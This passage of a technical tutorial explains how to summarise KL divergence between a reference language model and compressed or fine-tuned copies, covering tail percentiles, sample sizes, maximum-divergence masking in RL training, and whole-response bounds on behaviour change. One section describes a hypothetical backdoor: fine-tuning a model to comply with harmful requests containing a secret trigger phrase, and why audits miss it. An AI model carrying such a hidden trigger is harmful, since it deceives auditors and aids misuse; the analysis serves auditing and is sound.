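The 8-bit model has a lower median and lower percentiles than the 6-bit model but a higher mean, so its tail must be heavier. Half of its tokens have a divergence of at most 0.0006, the next 45 percent at most 0.0045, and the next 4 percent at most 0.030. Together these tokens contribute at most 0.0035 to the mean of 0.014, so the top 1 percent must average at least 1.0 nats to supply the rest. A similar calculation shows that the 6-bit model's top 1 percent average at most 0.73 nats, even though its 99th percentile is almost four times as high as the 8-bit model's.

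A few unusual positions may be responsible for the 8-bit model's tail, since all six compressed copies of Qwen3.6-27B measured on this text had a maximum divergence between 21 and 27 nats. Anyone who computes a tail average should also look at the tokens in it.

### Average and tail divergence in three circuits

Averages and tails also give different impressions in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which examined *circuits*, small parts of a network that researchers believe perform a particular task. If a circuit does perform the task, the network should make nearly the same prediction when its other components receive misleading information.

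One circuit completes sentences such as "Sean gave a basketball to" with the name of the other person in the story. Another completes a range of years with a later year. The third supplies the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. For each input, the experiment replaced the outputs of all components outside the circuit with their outputs on a second input. It then computed the KL divergence between the full network's next-token distribution and the circuit's. The table shows the results for a million pairs of inputs per circuit that differed only in certain details, such as the names.

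| Circuit | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.59 | 0.42 | 2.49 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Years | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Python parameters | 1.38 | 1.11 | 4.57 | 6.06 | 9.97 |

The circuits rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them differ. The names circuit's mean is 43 percent of the Python circuit's, while its maximum is 89 percent. Its good average obscures its worst cases, in which it gave high probability to the wrong name.

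When the second input could be any other example of the task, the means rose to between 2.09 and 5.15 nats. The names circuit's largest divergences then often involved a kiss or a necklace, which no average over all inputs would show. The years circuit's ten worst cases all exceeded 5 nats, but in each one the circuit and the full network had the same top token.

### How many samples a percentile needs

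A small sample may contain too few values from the tail, in which case its 99th percentile can be well below the true one. To guard against this, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso take a slightly higher value from the sample as an upper bound. Write p for the percentile as a fraction and ε for a safety margin. The method has three steps:

1. Draw n independent samples and sort them in ascending order.
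2. Let r be (p + ε)n, rounded up, and take the r-th value as the bound.
3. Compute the probability that the bound is at least as high as the true percentile.

The bound is too low only if r or more samples come from the lower fraction p of the distribution. Each sample does so with probability p, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. The probability in step 3 is therefore F(r − 1; n, p), where F is the cumulative binomial distribution. The paper gives these sample sizes:

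| Percentile | Margin ε | Confidence | Independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.01 | 95% | 1,282 |
| 99th | 0.005 | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99th | 0.005 | 99% | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 0.0005 | 99.9% | 31,236 |

With 1,049 samples, about ten should lie above the true 99th percentile. The bound is the sixth-largest value, so it holds if at least six of the samples come from the top 1 percent. The margin is a difference in rank rather than in nats, so a margin of 0.005 means using the sample's 99.5th percentile, which may be far above its 99th if the tail is steep. The bound can therefore overstate the tail, though it protects against understating it.

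### Why 100,000 tokens may count as 1,000

The tokens in a response share a prompt, a topic and much of their context, so their divergences are not independent, and a response of 1,000 tokens provides fewer than 1,000 independent samples. The circuit experiments had a similar problem. They combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs to make a million pairs, and seven of the ten worst pairs for the Python circuit used the same replacement input. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest counting the million pairs as only 1,000 independent samples, which they regard as conservative. With that count, their confidence in the bound for the 99th percentile is 93.4 percent at a margin of 0.005.

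Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a standard correction for safety tests whose prompts come from shared templates. If samples come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between samples in the same group, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The same formula can be applied to tokens grouped by response. For 100 responses of 1,000 tokens, it gives:

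| Correlation ρ | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | about 50,000 |
| 0.01 | about 9,100 |
| 0.1 | 991 |
| 1 | 100 |

At a correlation ρ of 0.1, the 100,000 tokens amount to fewer than the 1,049 effective samples needed for the 99th percentile. Longer responses would not help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of responses divided by ρ, which is 1,000 here. Six more responses of the same length would be enough. The 99.9th percentile at 99.9 percent confidence would require about 3,150 responses in total.

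These numbers are only a guide, because the formula describes the variance of a mean. Kaur calls its use in binomial calculations a first-order heuristic. For a percentile, the relevant correlation is between whether one token exceeds the threshold and whether another in the same response does. This may differ from the correlation between their divergences.

Jiang and Jin's results suggest that differences between texts can be large. Their method's mean KL divergence was about 0.01 nats or less on three texts but 0.117 and 0.143 on the other two, which contributed 90 percent of the total. Treating the texts as five independent observations gives an overall mean of 0.057 with a standard error of 0.030. Some of this spread may come from a few extreme tokens rather than from dependence between tokens in the same text, but either way the 640 tokens give a less precise estimate of the mean than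 one might expect from a sample of that size.

Error bars that ignore correlation between tokens can be far too narrow. llama.cpp calculates the uncertainty of its mean by assuming that per-token divergences follow a Gaussian distribution. For one 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, it reports a mean of 0.0313 ± 0.0002. If tokens came in groups of 1,000 with a correlation of 0.01 within each group, an error bar that assumed independence would be too small by a factor of about 3.3.

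*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between results in the same group. Another option is to resample whole groups, as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can do. For divergences, this means repeatedly drawing responses at random with replacement, keeping all the tokens of each, and recomputing the summary. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty in the summary, whether it is a mean or a tail average. To compare two changed models, an analyst can use the same resampled responses for both and compute the difference between their summaries.

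Such a comparison would help with two 6-bit copies of Qwen3.6-27B whose mean divergences are 0.0287 and 0.0296 nats. The first also has the lower 99th percentile, but the second has the lower median and 95th percentile. Without an interval for the differences, it is unclear whether either copy is really closer to the original. Resampling cannot make up for missing prompts. If no sampled response contains a rare decisive token, no resample will either, and the interval may be misleadingly narrow.

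## The maximum over tokens

A single token with a large divergence is enough to raise the maximum, however long the response is. The mean dilutes the effect of such a token and most percentiles don't reflect it, so the maximum seems the natural summary when a few tokens determine a change in behavior. But the maximum depends heavily on which texts it covers and how long they are in total.

### The true maximum and the sampled maximum

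The *true maximum* is the largest per-token divergence in any context the reference model could reach, meaning any prompt followed by any partial response with nonzero probability under that model. The *sampled maximum* is the largest value in the scored texts. llama.cpp, for example, prints a sampled maximum.

The sampled maximum can't exceed the true maximum, so a sampled maximum of 2.65 nats shows that the true maximum is at least 2.65 nats. The sampled maximum doesn't set an upper limit, so the true maximum could be large even when the sampled one is only 0.01 nats.

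Nobody can find the true maximum divergence between two language models by checking every context. Models normally give every token some probability, so any string of tokens can occur unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has 10 billion possible two-token continuations. Most longer strings are gibberish, and two models may well disagree strongly about what follows some of them. The true maximum is therefore probably large for almost any two models, even if the change from one to the other is harmless.

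### Why whole-response divergence does not limit the maximum

Whole-response divergence is much easier to estimate than the true maximum, but a small value does not guarantee that the maximum is small. Li and colleagues prove this in *Trust Region Masking*. In their example, the reference model reaches one context with probability p, and the KL divergence is 1 nat in that context and zero everywhere else.

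The true maximum is 1, whatever p is. By the chain rule, whole-response KL weights each per-token divergence by the probability of reaching its context, so it is only p and approaches zero as p does.

The paper formally claims that no function of whole-response KL is always at least as large as the true maximum. The example does not strictly prove this, because a function that always equals 1 would be large enough in that example. Holding the whole-response KL at a fixed value s and setting the divergence in the rare context to s/p completes the proof. With s = 0.01, the maximum is 1 nat if p is 0.01 and 100 nats if p is 0.0001. Since KL divergence has no upper limit, no finite function of s is large enough for every p.

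### Behavior that appears only in rare situations

Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contain a certain phrase, and that 1 in 10,000 prompts is such a request. The KL divergence is 2.65 nats at the first response token after these prompts, as in change A, and zero everywhere else. Averaged over prompts, the whole-response KL is 0.000265 nats. If responses have 1,000 tokens, the mean per token is 0.000000265 nats.

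The sampled maximum would probably miss this behavior too. An audit of 1,000 random prompts has about a 10 percent chance of including the phrase. In the other 90 percent of audits, the maximum and every other summary are zero. For a 95 percent chance of including the phrase, the auditor needs about 30,000 prompts, or in general about 3/p, where p is the probability that a random prompt contains it.

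The small whole-response divergence is correct for this mixture of prompts because the behavior is rare there. But a service that answers 10 million such prompts will receive about 1,000 with the phrase, and a user who knows the phrase can put it in every request, which makes p equal to 1 for that user.

Choosing relevant contexts, as Qi and colleagues did with harmful answers from another model, is usually more efficient than drawing more random ones. This only works if the auditor can guess which situations matter, so a secret trigger phrase could still go unnoticed.

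### A training rule based on the maximum

Li and colleagues studied the maximum because, in reinforcement learning, the model that wrote the practice responses (here the reference model) can differ from the model in training (the changed model). The programs that run the two models may round numbers differently, and the reference model may still be using older weights.

To estimate how much an update will improve the average reward, training reweights each token by r, its probability under the changed model divided by its probability under the reference model. This corrects for the choice of that token, but the text before it still comes from the reference model, so the estimate has an error that can grow as the models diverge. If the error is at most B and the estimated gain is larger than B, the update is certain to improve the average reward.

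To control this error, Li and colleagues leave a response out of the update if its largest per-token KL(P‖Q) exceeds a threshold. They drop the whole response because ignoring only that token would leave the rest of the text, which depends on it, in the training data. An experiment in *FlashREINFORCE* by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) supports this. They applied the same threshold either to a response's average drift or to each token separately. When they masked individual tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed by step 1,237, and its accuracy on a competition test fell from 51.9 to 26.3 percent. When they dropped whole responses, training was still stable after 2,160 steps.

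The rule also needs full distributions, but production software for generating responses reports only the probabilities of the most likely tokens (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*). Combining all the other tokens into one gives a lower bound on the KL divergence, so a response could pass even though its exact maximum is slightly above the threshold.

### The error bounds at 4,096 tokens

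Let T be the response length, and let ε and δ be the true maximums of the per-token total variation and KL divergence, respectively. Rewards range from 0 to 1. The error at token t is at most 4ε times the total variation between the two models' distributions over the text written before t.

The classical bound assumes that each earlier token adds at most ε to the shift in the distribution of preceding tokens, so the shift at position t is at most (t − 1)ε. Summing over all positions gives a bound of 2T(T − 1)ε², which grows with the square of the response length T. The best of the new bounds in this example relies on the fact that the beginnings of responses cannot differ more than the whole responses do. If S is the total variation between whole responses, the sum is at most 4TεS.

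Li and colleagues compare the bounds for T = 4,096, δ = 0.0001 and a whole-response KL of 0.01. From the KL values alone, Pinsker's inequality gives ε ≤ 0.0071 and S ≤ 0.071. They also consider a case where the total variations are known to be smaller, with ε = 0.005 and S = 0.05.

| Bound | Formula | From KL values alone | With known total variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 2T(T − 1)ε² | 1,677 | 839 |
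| New | 4TεS | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The paper reports a 409-fold improvement, from 1,677 to 4.1, but those two numbers are based on different information. The improvement within either column is about 205-fold.

Li and colleagues call the classical bound vacuous because the reward cannot exceed 1. By that standard, a bound of 4.1 is vacuous too. In fact, if S is 0.05, the average reward cannot change by more than 0.05 in either direction. With the same ε and S, the new bound drops below 1 only for responses shorter than 1,000 tokens. The training experiments also use far looser thresholds than the one in this example. At a maximum KL of 0.05 and the same whole-response KL, the KL version of the new bound is about 183. The bounds show how the error can grow with length, but they don't explain why the rule works in practice.

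Hu and colleagues prove a bound that uses only average divergences over contexts the reference model reaches, instead of the maximum. For 4,096 tokens and a whole-response KL of 0.01, the bound is at most 579 if no single token can change the expected reward by more than 1. This is much looser than 8.2, but it doesn't depend on the maximum, which nobody can observe.

### What the guarantee requires

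The new bounds apply only if the true maximum is below the threshold, but the rule checks only the sampled maximum. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the rule redundant whenever the guarantee holds. In that case, no response can exceed the threshold, so the rule drops nothing. If the rule drops even one response, the true maximum is too high and the guarantee fails.

They therefore suggest testing the assumption by the share of responses accepted, which they recommend keeping above 70 percent. But at 70 percent, three in ten responses contradict the assumption. Even 1,000 acceptances in a row would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that no more than about 0.3 percent of responses exceed the threshold. In practice, the rule helps by removing responses that could cause large, erratic updates.

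The paper also gives a guarantee that assumes nothing about the true maximum. The guaranteed gain is the estimated gain minus the share of dropped responses, the whole-response total variation, and a bound on the error for the accepted responses. If 30 percent of responses are dropped, the estimated gain would have to exceed 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the guaranteed gain to be positive, which is a lot to expect from one update.

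### Results in training

In *Trust Region Masking*, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-MATH-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on the 2025 AIME competition with 32 attempts per problem. They generated the responses with one program and trained the model with another to create a realistic mismatch. Standard clipping, which limits the influence of individual tokens, made training less stable. They then tried limits on the maximum and on the average KL divergence of each response.

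| Rule | Threshold (nats) | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.05 | stable |
| Average | 0.001 | stable |
| Maximum | 0.1 | failed |
| Average | 0.002 | failed |
| Maximum and average together | 0.1 and 0.002 | stable |

The two loose rules work together because they reject different responses. A response of 4,096 tokens with a divergence of 8 nats at one token and zero elsewhere has an average of 0.00195 nats, so it passes the loose average rule but fails the maximum rule. A response with a divergence of 0.05 nats at every token passes the loose maximum rule but fails the average rule, because its average is 25 times the limit. The results come from one model and one training set, and doubling a threshold turned success into failure, so other models may need different values.

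*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested both rules on four Qwen3 models. The table shows the best average accuracy on the 2024 to 2026 AIME competitions.

| Model | Clipping only | Maximum rule | Average rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9% | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8.9% | 9.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 24.0% | 26.7% | 28.0% |
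| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 38.2% | 20.3% | 49.0% |

The maximum rule did worse than the average rule every time, and did by far the worst on the largest model. That model's responses could be up to 16,000 tokens long, compared with 8,000 for the others. It is also a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only a few of its many subnetworks to process each token. Both features can raise the maximum for reasons unrelated to training, but the experiment does not separate their effects from that of model size. Mao and colleagues also used the settings recommended by the original papers instead of tuning each rule for each model.

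On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same loose thresholds of 0.1 and 0.002, the combined rule performed about as well as a method that masks individual tokens. That method scored 10.9 percent, between the maximum rule's 9.7 percent and the average rule's 11.7 percent. The paper's own method, which masks tokens according to their position and the drift so far, scored highest on all four models, so dropping whole responses is not the only workable approach.

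*CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the maximum rule with the k2 estimate, ½(log r)², in place of exact KL divergence. The rule drops a response if k2 exceeds 0.05 at any token, which happens when the token's probability rises by more than about 37 percent or falls by more than about 27 percent. On four mathematics tests, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 43.7 percent without any rule for dropping responses, 54.8 percent with the maximum rule, and 61.6 and 63.5 percent with two rules based on averages. The corresponding figures for the 9-billion-parameter model were 64.1, 66.9, 67.3 and 70.4 percent.

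The maximum rule helped, but less than the averages, even though it dropped more responses. The comparison somewhat favors the averages because Zhang and colleagues tried four or five thresholds for each average and only one for the maximum. The sampled-token version of the maximum rule is also much stricter than the exact version for unlikely tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.014 and the other tokens keep their proportions, k2 is 0.057, which is enough to drop the response, while the exact KL divergence is only 0.0006 nats.

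### How the maximum grows with length

Scoring more tokens can raise the sampled maximum but never lower it. In llama.cpp's comparison of two 16-bit formats, the 99.9th percentile of token-level divergence was 0.0008 nats and the maximum was 0.0122. A random sample of 1,000 of those tokens would have about a 63 percent chance of containing a value above 0.0008, but would probably not include the maximum. The same pair of models could therefore have a much smaller maximum on a short text than on a long one.

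Because the maximum tends to rise as more tokens are included, comparing the maxima of two compressed models makes sense only if both have processed the same text, or at least the same amount of similar text. Another option is to divide the text into blocks of equal length, take the maximum in each block and average the results. Adding more blocks then makes the estimate more precise without systematically raising it. However, the averaging again dilutes the effect of a decisive token that appears in only one block.

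In training, the same effect penalises long responses. Li and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that every token has the same independent probability q of exceeding the threshold. The chance of accepting a response of T tokens is then (1 − q)ᵀ.

| Response length | Accepted if q = 0.00001 | Accepted if q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 4,096 tokens | 96.0% | 66.4% |
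| 16,384 tokens | 84.9% | 19.4% |

Tokens are not independent. If the large values cluster in a few responses, acceptance falls more slowly than it would under independence. Still, the rule tends to remove long chains of reasoning even if their tokens are no worse than those of short ones, and difficult problems often need long chains.

### When numerical noise sets the maximum

A maximum can also come from rounding, even when two programs run the same weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores each expert and selects the highest-scoring ones. If two scores are nearly equal, a tiny rounding difference can change which expert the model uses. This can cause the 900-fold changes in probability that Li and colleagues describe. For example, a token's probability might fall from 0.9 to about 0.001. If one other token gains the lost probability, the KL divergence is 5.9 nats, more than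 twice the value for change A.

Such a value reflects a real difference between the programs that could affect what a user sees, but it doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning or any other intended change. Comparing the reference model with itself, using the same two programs and the same text, would show how large a maximum this noise produces. Hu and colleagues also describe routing replay, which removes this source of noise by having the training program reuse the expert choices recorded when the response was written.

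Even without numerical noise, the largest value may come from a trivial token, such as the dollar signs in the first section.

### Length-neutral variants

Li and colleagues offer two alternatives to the maximum to avoid its bias against long responses. The simpler one, Sequence-Error Ratio (SER), averages |r − 1| over the response and drops the response if the average exceeds a threshold. They recommend a threshold between 0.03 and 0.10. If the reference model writes the text, the expected value of |r − 1| at a position is twice the total variation there.

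The other variant, *Length-Neutral Trust Region Masking*, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The weight of token t is the smallest of 1, (T − t)ε and √((T − t)δ/2). Early tokens count more because they can influence more of the text. With the values in the 4,096-token example, the weight falls from 0.45 at the first token to zero at the last. This weighting makes sense for the training error, but an auditor who used it could miss a change in a final answer such as "yes" or "no". The variant's error guarantee still requires a limit on the true maximum.

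Both variants are averages, so they also dilute single large values. SER is especially insensitive to falling probabilities. In the router example, r is about 0.001, so |r − 1| is about 1. In a response of 4,096 tokens, that token adds 0.0002 to the average, and it would take more than 120 such tokens to reach even the lower recommended threshold. A single token whose probability rose 900-fold would add 0.22 and exceed both thresholds.

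The rule in *CARM* averages |log r|, so a tenfold rise at one token and a tenfold fall at another do not cancel out. When Zhang and colleagues averaged log r with its sign, about 90 percent of the total change in one response of 8,619 tokens canceled. But even with absolute values, their strictest threshold would allow 11 changes by a factor of 900 in a response of 4,096 tokens, provided the other tokens did not change.

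Hu and colleagues use an average KL divergence computed over two outcomes, the written token and any other token. After about 5,900 updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this rule scored 33.7 percent on two AIME competitions, versus 30.6 percent without it. They did not test the maximum rule in the same setting. Their measure can miss a large change at a position it scores. Suppose the written token keeps a probability of 0.5, while a second token falls from 0.49 to 0.01 and a third rises from 0.01 to 0.49. The two-outcome divergence is zero, but the full KL divergence is 1.87 nats.

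## Divergence between whole responses

Whole-response divergence compares the probabilities of complete responses, so it can bound how much the rate of any behavior differs between the two models. Unlike the maximum token-level divergence, it gives little weight to contexts that the reference model rarely reaches.

### The chain rule

Let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities that the reference model and the changed model give to a complete response y. The whole-response KL divergence is

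KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over all possible responses y

There are far too many possible responses to compute this directly, but the chain rule turns it into a sum over tokens. Li and colleagues and *Sparse but Critical* both prove it, in three steps:

1. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The log-ratio of the response, log(P(y)/Q(y)), is therefore the sum of its tokens' log-ratios.
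2. Average both sides over responses that the reference model writes. The left side becomes KL(P‖Q), and the right side becomes a sum of average log-ratios, one for each position.
3. At any position, hold the preceding text fixed. The reference model draws the next token from its own distribution, so the average log-ratio over that token is the per-token KL divergence dₜ.

The result is

KL(P‖Q) = average of (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) over responses from P

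*Sparse but Critical* handles responses of different lengths by treating each finished response as if it repeated its end token forever. Both models then give that token probability 1, so the extra positions add nothing to the divergence. The first end token does count, because the models may give different probabilities of stopping there.

For example, suppose responses have two tokens and the first is "yes" or "no", with P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5). The divergence at the first token is 0.368 nats, as in the first section. Let the divergence at the second token be 0.02 nats after "yes" and 1 nat after "no". The whole-response divergence is 0.368 + 0.9 · 0.02 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.486 nats.

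Real models have too many possible contexts to list, so an experimenter estimates the sum from sampled responses, for instance with Amini and colleagues' low-noise method, described in the second section.

### When the text comes from elsewhere

The 0.9 and 0.1 in the example are the reference model's own probabilities of reaching each context. Text from another source weights the contexts differently. If the changed model writes the responses, half of them begin with "no", and the average sum is 0.368 + 0.5 · 0.02 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.878. If a person writes answers that all begin with "yes", the average sum is 0.388. Neither number is a divergence between the two models' whole responses, so neither can be used to guarantee anything about behavior. In the worst case, the models differ only after "no", and the human-written answers give a divergence of zero.

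Text that the reference model wrote by always choosing its most likely token has the same problem, since in this example it would always begin with "yes". If users sample with a top-p cutoff, the divergence between the truncated distributions limits what they see, not the divergence between the full ones. That divergence can be infinite, because the changed model's cutoff may exclude a token that the reference model can still write.

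JS divergence does not add up in this way. A per-token JS divergence of 0.01 nats at 1,000 positions sums to 10 nats, but the JS divergence between whole responses can never exceed 0.693 nats. *Sparse but Critical* derives the exact relationship. The midpoint of two whole-response distributions weights each model's next-token distribution by how likely that model makes the text so far. If the text is nine times as likely under P as under Q, the weights are 0.9 for P and 0.1 for Q. The exact sum uses these weights and takes half of its contexts from each model.

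For total variation, the sum of the per-token distances is only an upper limit on the distance between whole responses. The classical bound in the previous section relies on this limit. If the distance is 0.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the limit is 10, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

### Sums, means and length-normalized ratios

Dividing whole-response divergence by the number of tokens hides how much divergence accumulates over the response. A mean of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.1 nats over 100 tokens and 10 nats over 10,000. A total of 0.1 nats allows little change in behavior, while 10 nats allows almost any change.

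A quantity from reinforcement learning looks similar but measures something else. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) presents a training method, GSPO, that weights each response by a length-normalized likelihood ratio:

s(y) = ( Q(y) / P(y) )^(1/T) = exp( (log r₁ + … + log r_T) / T )

Here rₜ is the changed model's probability of token t divided by the reference model's, so s is the geometric mean of these ratios. GSPO takes the T-th root of their product because changes at a few tokens could otherwise make the ratio fluctuate widely, and because responses of different lengths would need different limits. But those few tokens may decide the behavior. In change A, the probability of a refusal's first token falls from 0.95 to 0.05, which makes the refusal 19 times less likely. If the refusal is 1,000 tokens long and we ignore the small changes at other tokens, s is 0.997.

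Two responses with very different changes in probability can also have the same s, as *ReSPO* (2026) points out. If the average log-ratio is 0.01, then s is 1.01 at any length, but a 100-token response has become 2.7 times as likely and a 1,000-token response about 22,000 times as likely. According to *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the full ratio corrects exactly for the difference between the models during training but is very noisy, while the normalized ratio is stable but biased.

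The average of −log(Q(y)/P(y)) over the reference model's responses is the whole-response KL divergence. The average of −log s equals that divergence divided by T, but only if all responses have the same length. For a single response, log s can be positive or negative, and increases in probability at some tokens can cancel decreases at others.

### How far the rate of a behavior can move

Take any yes-or-no property of a response, such as whether it refuses, contains a certain word or gives the correct answer. Let a be its rate under the reference model and b its rate under the changed model. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains reasoning models on their own safe responses, includes a derivation that splits the whole-response divergence into three parts:

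KL(P‖Q) = kl(a‖b) + a · KL(yes) + (1 − a) · KL(no)

where kl(a‖b) = a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The first part is the KL divergence between two distributions that have only two outcomes, "yes" and "no". KL(yes) is the divergence between the models' distributions over responses that have the property, and KL(no) is the same for responses that lack it. Neither can be negative, so

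kl(a‖b) ≤ KL(P‖Q)

This is the *two-outcome bound*. It holds for every yes-or-no behavior at once, including behaviors nobody has thought to test. It also holds if an imperfect automatic judge labels the refusals, provided the judge applies the same procedure to both models' responses.

*Pinsker's inequality* is simpler and weaker:

|a − b| ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 )

Pinsker's inequality follows from the two-outcome bound because kl(a‖b) is always at least 2(a − b)². For small changes, kl(a‖b) is close to (a − b)² / (2a(1 − a)). When a is 50 percent, this approximation equals 2(a − b)², so Pinsker's inequality is nearly tight. When a is 0.1 percent, the approximation is about 250 times 2(a − b)², so Pinsker's inequality greatly overstates how much the rate of a rare behavior can change.

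No formula gives the largest possible b directly, but a computer can find it by trial. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends this and notes that the result is always at least as tight as any simplification. For rare behaviors, the simplification b ≤ a + √(2aK) + 2K, where K is the whole-response divergence, is tighter than Pinsker's inequality.

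The bounds need the full divergence. Combining unlikely tokens into one, as Felicio's method does, can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that a small value after grouping does not prove the full divergence is small. A guarantee computed from the grouped value covers only behaviors that do not depend on which of the combined tokens the model wrote.

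### A rare behavior at 0.01 nats

Suppose the whole-response divergence is 0.01 nats and the reference model shows some harmful behavior in 0.1 percent of its responses. Solving kl(0.001‖b) = 0.01 for b gives 0.0135, so the rate can rise to at most about 1.35 percent. Pinsker's inequality allows an increase of √0.005, or 7.07 percentage points, which gives a limit of about 7.2 percent. The simplified formula gives 2.5 percent. The table shows how the difference between these bounds shrinks for more common behaviors.

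| Rate under the reference model | Highest rate, two-outcome bound | Highest rate, Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.35% | 7.2% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 14.8% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 57.0% | 57.1% |

Even the sharper bound allows the rare behavior to become more than 13 times as common, which could be serious in a widely used model. If the 0.01 nats were instead KL(Q‖P), measured on the changed model's responses, the limit would be 0.82 percent, because that direction gives more weight to new behavior.

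The bound can also be used in reverse to find the smallest divergence that can produce a given change. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses it this way for mathematics problems that a model seldom solves. Raising the success rate from 1 to 50 percent requires a KL(Q‖P) of at least 1.61 nats, whatever the training method. Cutting refusals from 95 to 5 percent requires a KL(P‖Q) of at least 2.65 nats. Change A reaches exactly this minimum at its first token, so no other change could remove those refusals with a smaller KL(P‖Q).

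All of these limits apply only to the prompts used to measure the divergence. A small average can hide a large change on rare prompts, as in the trigger-phrase example in the previous section. *ThinkSafe* cautions that its analysis does not show that a model's behavior stays the same on a different mix of prompts.

### Why the guarantee is empty for long responses

Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit once the whole-response divergence reaches 2 nats, because it then allows a behavior's probability to change by up to 100 percentage points. Ordinary compression produces that much divergence in a few hundred tokens. Helcig and colleagues report a mean KL divergence of 0.004 nats per token for a 5.6-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which they consider practically indistinguishable from the original. At that rate, the divergence reaches 2 nats after 500 tokens.

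Reasoning models write much more than that. In the same paper, Qwen3-8B averaged 2,356 tokens per response to school mathematics problems. The next table applies the two-outcome bound to responses of that length and a behavior with a starting rate of 0.1 percent. Its first two rows use llama.cpp's figures from the first section. The means come from different texts, so the sums are only illustrations.

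| Models compared | Mean per token (nats) | Sum over 2,356 tokens (nats) | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B in two 16-bit formats | 0.000025 | 0.059 | 6.2% |
| Llama 3 8B and its 8-bit copy | 0.0014 | 3.3 | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its 5.6-bit copy | 0.004 | 9.4 | over 99.9% |

For the whole-response divergence to stay at 0.01 nats over this length, the mean per-token divergence would have to be about 0.000004 nats. Even switching between two 16-bit number formats produces a mean six times that.

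Behavior can stay nearly the same even when the bound is too loose to guarantee it. Helcig and colleagues' 5.7-bit copy of Qwen3-8B answered 93.8 percent of the mathematics problems correctly, compared with 94.1 percent for the original, and its responses had the same average length. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which every small divergence pushes the same behavior in the same direction. Compression errors usually don't share a direction, but the changes from fine-tuning on a particular behavior might.

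The guarantee is more useful for a behavior that the model settles early. The chain rule also applies to the beginning of a response, so if the first 20 tokens determine whether the model refuses, only their divergences count. At 0.004 nats each, they add up to 0.08 nats, and a refusal rate of 95 percent could fall no lower than about 81.5 percent. The auditor should measure the divergence at these 20 positions directly instead of multiplying the overall mean by 20, because divergence after safety training or fine-tuning tends to be highest at the start. This method doesn't work for a behavior that can occur anywhere in a response, such as a security flaw in a long program.

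### The divergence does not identify the behavior

Changes A and B from the first section have the same whole-response divergence, 3.649 nats, which guarantees only that a refusal rate of 95 percent will not fall below 1.7 percent. A lowers the rate almost that far. B has a tiny divergence at the first token, so if that token determines whether the model refuses, B can change the rate by only a few percentage points.

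The three-part formula separates the divergence due to refusals from the rest. In change A, the fall in refusals accounts for 2.65 of the 3.649 nats, or 73 percent. The rest comes from differences in wording among refusals and among compliant answers. In change B, refusals account for at most 0.003649 nats, or 0.1 percent. But calculating these shares requires both models' refusal rates, which are already enough to tell whether refusals changed.

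Helcig and colleagues give an example of one behavior changing while another barely does. They ran a uniform 4-bit copy of Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems, three times each. Its accuracy was 94.6 percent, slightly above the original's 94.1, but its reasoning was 2.9 percent longer, which makes the model more expensive to run. The increase is small compared with the variation between runs of the same problem, but it is highly significant in a paired test (p = 0.000005). A whole-response divergence would include both the length and the correctness of the answers without separating them.

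### The first divergent token

*Greedy decoding* always picks the most likely token, so each model has only one response to each prompt. The KL divergence between two models' response distributions for a prompt is then zero if their responses are identical and infinite if they differ. The number of matching tokens before the responses first differ is more informative.

*Divergent Token Metrics* (Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures of divergence over a whole response. The reference model writes a greedy response, and the changed model then processes that text in a single pass. The *first divergent token* measure is the number of response tokens before the first position where the changed model's top token differs from the written one. If there is no such position, it equals the length of the response. The *share of divergent tokens* is, despite its name, a count of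 all such positions.

The first measure is symmetric between the models, because their greedy responses are identical up to the first disagreement. The second measure depends on which model generates the text, because the positions after that disagreement belong to a response that only one of the models would have produced.

Deiseroth and colleagues developed these measures as an alternative to *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model gives to the tokens of a text. They prove that two models can have almost the same perplexity on a text and still differ in their top token at every step of a greedy response. Near-ties like the one in the first section are enough to make this possible.

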